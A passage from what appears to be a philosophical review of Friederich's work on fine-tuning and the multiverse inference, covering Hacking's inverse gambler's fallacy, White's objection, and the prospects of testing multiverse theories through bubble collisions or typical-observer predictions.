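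That person would have been right about the planets, but Hacking's gambler would also have been right on a busy night, so a true conclusion doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. The planet case seems easy because astronomers have found other planets by looking. Once we know they exist, it hardly matters whether we say that we had to be on a suitable planet or that ours was lucky. Friederich makes a similar point about our ancestors. Every one of them over the past 500 million years survived long enough to reproduce, which was extremely unlikely beforehand. We don't need to infer from this that they had less fortunate siblings, because we have plenty of other evidence that they did.

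Friederich concludes that our standards of rationality may not determine whether the inference to a multiverse is a fallacy. The theorems don't remove this doubt, since a defender of White can still take this universe's existence as given, as *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* does. But they make the choice clearer, because anyone who rejects the inference must now say which assumption they deny.

Independent evidence of other universes would make the question matter much less. If our universe is one of many bubbles, another may have collided with it and left traces that astronomers could detect. If the universes never touch, physicists would have to test a multiverse theory by checking whether we see what it predicts a typical observer would see. They would again have to decide who counts as an observer, and eternal inflation may produce infinitely many observers. Friederich expects good evidence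 to be very hard to obtain even if some multiverse theory is true.
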